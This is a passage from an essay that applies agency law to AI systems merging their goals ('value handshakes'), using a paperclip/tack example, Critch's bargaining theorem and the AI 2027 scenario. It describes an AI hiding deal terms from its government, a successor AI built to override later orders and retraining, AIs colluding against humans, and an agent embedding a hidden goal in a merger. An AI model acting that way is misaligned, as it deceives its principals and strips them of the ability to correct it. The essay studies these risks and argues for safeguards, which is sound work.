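Even a carefully worded agreement can't protect the tack company from later events. Suppose the merged system, which still gives clips a weight of 0.6, learns to make 1.5 clips from each unit of T. Each unit is now worth 0.9 points as clips and 0.8 as tacks, so the system stops making tacks without breaking the agreement. If the companies had swapped materials instead, the tack company would still own 40 units of T and have an AI that turned them into tacks.

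A swap leaves two rivals with separate forces, so the clip AI might take the P and then attack. Each new discovery could also start another round of bargaining. A merger removes the opponent, which is a better reason to merge than the extra clips and tacks, since trade could supply those.

### Why the weights would move

The two AIs in the example agree about the odds, but real rivals would often disagree about the future. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that this disagreement affects the kind of joint system they should want. He considered two players, such as countries or companies, who build one machine to act for both. Each has its own goals and beliefs, knows what the other believes, and will not change its mind any further before they build the machine.

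Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Each player judges the policies by its own beliefs. He proved that the machine must start with some pair of weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and then behave as if they changed with everything it observes. After observations *o*, the weights become

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) and *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*),

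where *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that the first player's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. The player who predicted better gets more weight. The machine must also use each player's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action would serve that player.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake for Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. They both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on what the robot will see. If the weights start out equal, a red cake changes them to nine to one in Alice's favour.

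No machine with fixed weights can follow that policy. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports maximising a fixed weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and Critch's result reduces to it when the players share the same beliefs. Dai's 2008 proposal averaged the AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, such a system would cut the cake in half, and both players would expect less than they could have had.

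Critch's condition concerns efficiency, not fairness, and he points out that a machine that serves only the first player also satisfies it. His theorem doesn't ensure that each player does at least as well as it would without a deal, and players may gain by lying about their beliefs or exaggerating their alternatives. The theorem also assumes that the players have nothing left to learn from each other. In reality, Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows.

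These limits matter in the clip case. Suppose the clip AI thinks there is a 60% chance that a distant star has planets, and the tack AI thinks there is a 40% chance. The planets are of no use to either AI. The two merge efficiently, with a starting weight of 0.6 on clips. If the successor finds planets, the weights move to 0.36 for clips and 0.16 for tacks. Clips then have about 69% of the total, which is above two-thirds, so the successor stops making tacks. If it finds none, the weights become equal and it makes 80 tacks as before. By its own beliefs, the tack AI can expect only 48 tacks, fewer than the 56 from a simple split, so it should refuse that starting weight.

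A company that approved "60% for clips" would have approved only the starting weight. To understand the deal, it would also need to know the rule for changing the weights and which discoveries could leave it with nothing.

### Comparing the merger with a settlement

Suppose the clip company told its AI to get the best deal it could and didn't mention mergers. The law on settlements is a good guide to the swap of materials. Section 22 of the lawyers' Restatement lets a client authorise a particular decision in advance. Similarly, the clip company could tell its AI to accept any swap that leaves the company able to make at least 110 clips.

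Those instructions wouldn't cover the merger at 0.6, even though it also produces 120 clips. The cyclist's lawyer had the same problem when an offer above the cyclist's minimum required her to promise silence. A minimum is the least a principal will accept in return for ordinary concessions, which don't include giving up an agent of one's own.

This is also where the comparison with a legal settlement fails. A client who settles gives up a claim, but she can spend the money on anything she likes, and her lawyer still follows her instructions in her other cases. After the merger, the clip company has clips but no longer has an agent that follows its instructions.

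### Comparing it with a concession of guilt

Under *McCoy*, the client chooses the objective of a criminal defence. If the clip company has told its AI never to work for tacks, the company's position closely resembles the client's. The AI can't justify disobeying on the ground that it would make more clips that way.

But the clip company has said nothing. In *Nixon*, the court let a lawyer go ahead with a plan he had explained to a client who didn't respond, so the criminal cases don't clearly forbid the merger. Those cases also protect a person's right to decide what a court hears about him. The clip company has no similar interest in how it is described, though a country or a religious charity might.

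A harder objection is that rewriting the AI is just a means, like replacing an old machine with a better one, and lawyers may choose many means without asking their clients. The company's objective is still clips, and it gets 24 more from the merger than from a simple split. The merger changes only the AI's objective.

That description is fair on the day of the deal, but it becomes less accurate each time something changes, because the company can no longer tell the system to do otherwise. An owner who replaces a machine can replace it again, whereas a lasting merger would take away all the company's later choices of means. That makes it hard to treat the merger as just another choice of means.

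### Comparing it with a merger vote and an express grant

The clip AI could act like a Delaware board selling a corporation. It could bargain over the weights, the units and the rule for changing them, and then give the company finished terms to accept or reject, so the company wouldn't have to follow the bargaining.

The analogy is weaker after the vote. Alder's shareholders would get cash to spend on whatever they cared about, and could seek appraisal if they thought the amount was too low. No market or court could put a price on a 40% weight in a superintelligent system's goals. The clip company would have to work out what that weight would produce in many possible futures, and it might have no one to consult except the AI that negotiated the deal.

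To authorise a value handshake beforehand, a company would need to do more than tell its agent to "get the best deal you can". The uniform power of attorney statute requires an express grant before an agent can delegate her authority to someone else or change who benefits from the principal's life insurance. A value handshake resembles both, since it hands the company's affairs to a successor and gives a rival a share in what the successor does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a similar default in the common law, where an agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent or in an emergency.

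The words "you may merge with another AI" name the kind of act being authorized, as the statute requires. But lawmakers accept powers that broad partly because a principal like Helen may become too ill to decide, and because an agent like Ruth still owes her duties after using one. Neither reason applies to the clip company. It can still read and answer a message, and the successor AI would owe it nothing beyond whatever the formula produced.

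### The case for implied authority

The clip AI could argue that a merger is necessary to its principal's objectives and therefore within its implied authority. A destructive fight is worth 72 clips to its principal, while the merger produces 120, and a company that cares about clips would surely want more of them.

This compares the merger with the wrong alternative. The AI has to show that the merger was necessary, but the swap also produces 120 clips. The argument is stronger if the tack AI refuses to swap because it doesn't trust the clip AI to keep the peace. Even then, the advantage shows only that the company would have been sensible to agree, and the saleswoman's lawyer could have said the same about the $140,000.

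A better argument is that superintelligent AIs might act so fast that a day's consultation would lose the war. The emergency exception that Kolt quotes from the Restatement applies when "communication between agent and principal is not feasible" and the agent must act to protect the principal's interests. The clip AI could say that communication with people who need a week to read a proposal is, for practical purposes, not feasible.

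But a principal who is slow to respond can still be reached. The exception is also for unforeseen circumstances, and anyone who sends a superintelligent AI to deal with a rival can foresee that the rival may propose a merger. Even in an emergency, an agent may do only what the emergency requires, which may be a ceasefire or a temporary exchange of materials. Still, if the clip AI had to merge within a minute or lose everything, it's hard to believe the company would want it to wait. But if a rule allowed mergers in such cases, only the AI would be in a position to say whether one had arisen.

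The AI might also argue that asking is pointless because the company can't understand the terms. Aghion and Tirole's model gives this some support, since an uninformed company would probably approve the merger anyway. But the company wouldn't need to follow the mathematics. It could understand a sentence such as "If we find planets, there will be no more tacks," and it could have someone else check the explanation. If nobody could explain the deal to the company, its approval would be worthless, but that wouldn't transfer the decision to the AI.

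In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. If so, a company that insists on approving every merger may lose to one that doesn't. The competitive pressure could be intense if several AIs were closely matched, as in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario in which the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind it. This is a serious reason for a principal to consider authorising mergers in advance, but it isn't evidence that a principal who never mentioned them has done so.

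### The case against

An advance authorisation would have to be specific, informed and revocable to meet the standards the law sets for lawyers. To be specific, it would have to name the rival, the units, the starting weights and the rule for changing them. The company could write that only if it knew roughly what deal was coming, and then it could approve the deal itself almost as easily.

Revocability is the hardest to preserve. Dai points out that an AI that humans can shut down or alter probably couldn't merge with one that they can't, or with one that different people control. The tack AI won't accept a successor that the clip company can retrain the following week, so the merger requires giving up that control. A client also can't undo a settlement once her lawyer has accepted an offer she approved. By analogy, permanence doesn't make a merger unlawful, but it makes it more important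 that the company knew the terms beforehand.

The AI also has a conflict of interest, because it is negotiating over what its own successor will pursue. If training has left it with a goal slightly different from the company's, such as making clips of a certain shape, it could use the merger to build that goal into a system nobody can correct. Nobody could detect this from the agreed weight. A human agent would have to disclose such a stake under § 8.06. An AI may be unable to report such a goal accurately, so the company has reason to have someone else inspect the successor before it agrees.

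### A deal in a fictional 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described a bargain of this kind in their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario is fiction written as a forecast, so it can't show how AIs would behave, but it is detailed enough to apply the rules to.

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, an American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 negotiate in July 2028. Safer-4 is loyal to its American overseers, while DeepCent-2 secretly has goals of its own. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and they write a decoy peace treaty for the public. To enforce both agreements, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which puts the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two countries gradually replace their computer chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1.

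Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy. Under agency law, China has not consented to the real terms, because its agent hid both those terms and its own interest in them. Around 2030, China's AI systems help bring down its government.

The two AIs divide resources, as in the swap, and Consensus-1 enforces the division without necessarily pursuing a mixture of their goals, so this isn't quite a value handshake. But Consensus-1 ranks the treaty above later orders, so both governments lose the power to change their minds. A trade in resources can therefore take as much control from a principal as a merger would, depending on how the parties enforce it. The clip company should ask about enforcement as well as the weight.

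In the scenario's other ending, neither AI is loyal, and they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. A rule about authority would not help in that case, because the AIs have stopped acting as anyone's agents.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by the same team, describes an outcome the team would prefer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the principals in it, the United States and China, strike a verified deal themselves before superintelligence arrives and keep the process reversible.

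### Whose consent counts

In the example so far, the clip company is the only principal. A real AI agent would also have a developer, and a merger between powerful systems would affect people who had hired neither system.

If the clip company rents its AI, the developer may have reserved the right to update the model. That right covers improving the service, not making it work for a competitor, so the developer couldn't rely on it to approve the merger alone. The clip company couldn't approve the whole merger either, because it can commit only its own factories and perhaps the copy of the model that works for it. If the merger would rewrite the model that other customers use, each of them has as much at stake as the heater clients had in their joint settlement, and the clip company has no authority to decide for them.

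Kolt argues that aligning one AI with one person is too narrow, because the AI may harm everyone else while serving its user faithfully. He wants AI agents to take account of a broader set of interests. That is a good reason for an AI to refuse a merger that would strip a region of its iron. But it doesn't establish who can accept one on the region's behalf, since members of the public don't become principals merely because a deal would harm them.

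When a government is the principal, people will also disagree about who speaks for it. Critch's model treats each country as one player with one set of beliefs and goals, which keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out disagreement within the country. In *AI 2027*, an opposition candidate says that Congress, not an unelected committee, should control the AIs, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. In the scenario, dividing property rights in space is one of the matters that need a collective decision, but by then Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 have already agreed how much of space each of them gets.

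A vote of the legislature would be slow, and most members wouldn't understand the terms much better than the clip company would. But compared with a committee's approval, it would give more people a chance to spot a bad term and let voters later identify who had accepted it. These advantages would matter little if the merged system no longer took orders from anyone.

### Whether the other side must check

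The tack AI knows that it is dealing with an agent. The clip company has indicated that its AI may trade materials by putting it in charge of its factories and sending it to negotiate. But the company has done nothing to suggest that the AI may stop working for the company. A reasonable counterparty would ask whether the AI may do that, so the clip AI probably has no apparent authority to merge.

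Rasmusen's test, which puts the loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily, gives the same answer. Under Dai's plan, each AI would inspect the successor's goal during construction, and an AI that can do that can also message the clip company. The inspection doesn't replace the message, because a successor might perfectly follow the formula the AIs agreed on even though one of the companies never agreed to it.

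The tack AI may prefer not to ask whether the clip company approves the deal, because the company might refuse, stall, or use what it learns to strengthen its position. Those risks are real, but they all arise because the company may not want the deal, which is what asking is meant to find out. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 helps write the decoy treaty, so it can hardly claim to believe that China has approved the real one.

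Getting a trustworthy answer could be difficult because the message might pass through systems that the clip AI controls. *AI 2027* considers whether the White House could warn China about DeepCent-2 by speaking under a lie detector, and concludes that China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AIs, while one built by Chinese AIs might be rigged. A better check would give each principal a part in the final step, for example by designing the successor so that it can't start until both companies have entered keys that their AIs never held. A coerced or deceived company might still enter its key, but an AI couldn't complete the merger in secret.

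The check has to come before the merger, because no court could unwind it once the original AIs were gone and the successor controlled the assets.

### What agency law can't do, and what design might

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, but argues that the law's usual remedies may not work on them. Damages don't deter an AI that doesn't value money. A developer could make it value money, but that would give it the self-interest that makes human agents unreliable. People can't easily monitor decisions that an AI makes at superhuman speed, and a second AI assigned to watch the first may fail in the same ways. A principal can normally dismiss a disloyal agent, but a capable AI might resist. After a value handshake, there would be no separate agent left to dismiss.

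If punishment comes too late, the limits have to be part of the AI's design. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would require developers to build AI agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. The law would place duties on the AI agents directly, as it already does on companies. They think this fits agency law because agency law developed on the assumption that agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law" (quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

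Such a design could make a real difference for a government's AI. If a constitution requires the legislature to approve treaties, a law-following AI couldn't make one on a president's word, let alone on its own initiative. The clip company would get less protection, because the proposal focuses on laws such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and an agent that exceeds its instructions usually breaches only a private duty to its principal. Developers would have to add that duty to the laws the AI must follow.

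Existing law may also not cover the act itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when people take them are harmful when superhuman AI systems do. An employee who slowly comes to sympathise with a competitor's aims breaks no law, but an AI whose aims changed in the same direction could redirect a whole company's resources towards them.

The economist Robin Hanson hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws for this, because they can combine their goals, and he doubts that law would matter much to them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this objection, because it doesn't depend on AIs finding the law useful. But the merged AI would have to inherit the duty to obey the law, and a rival AI without that duty might refuse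 to merge on those terms. A developer who builds in the duty has to accept that its AI will sometimes lose a deal that would have made more paperclips.
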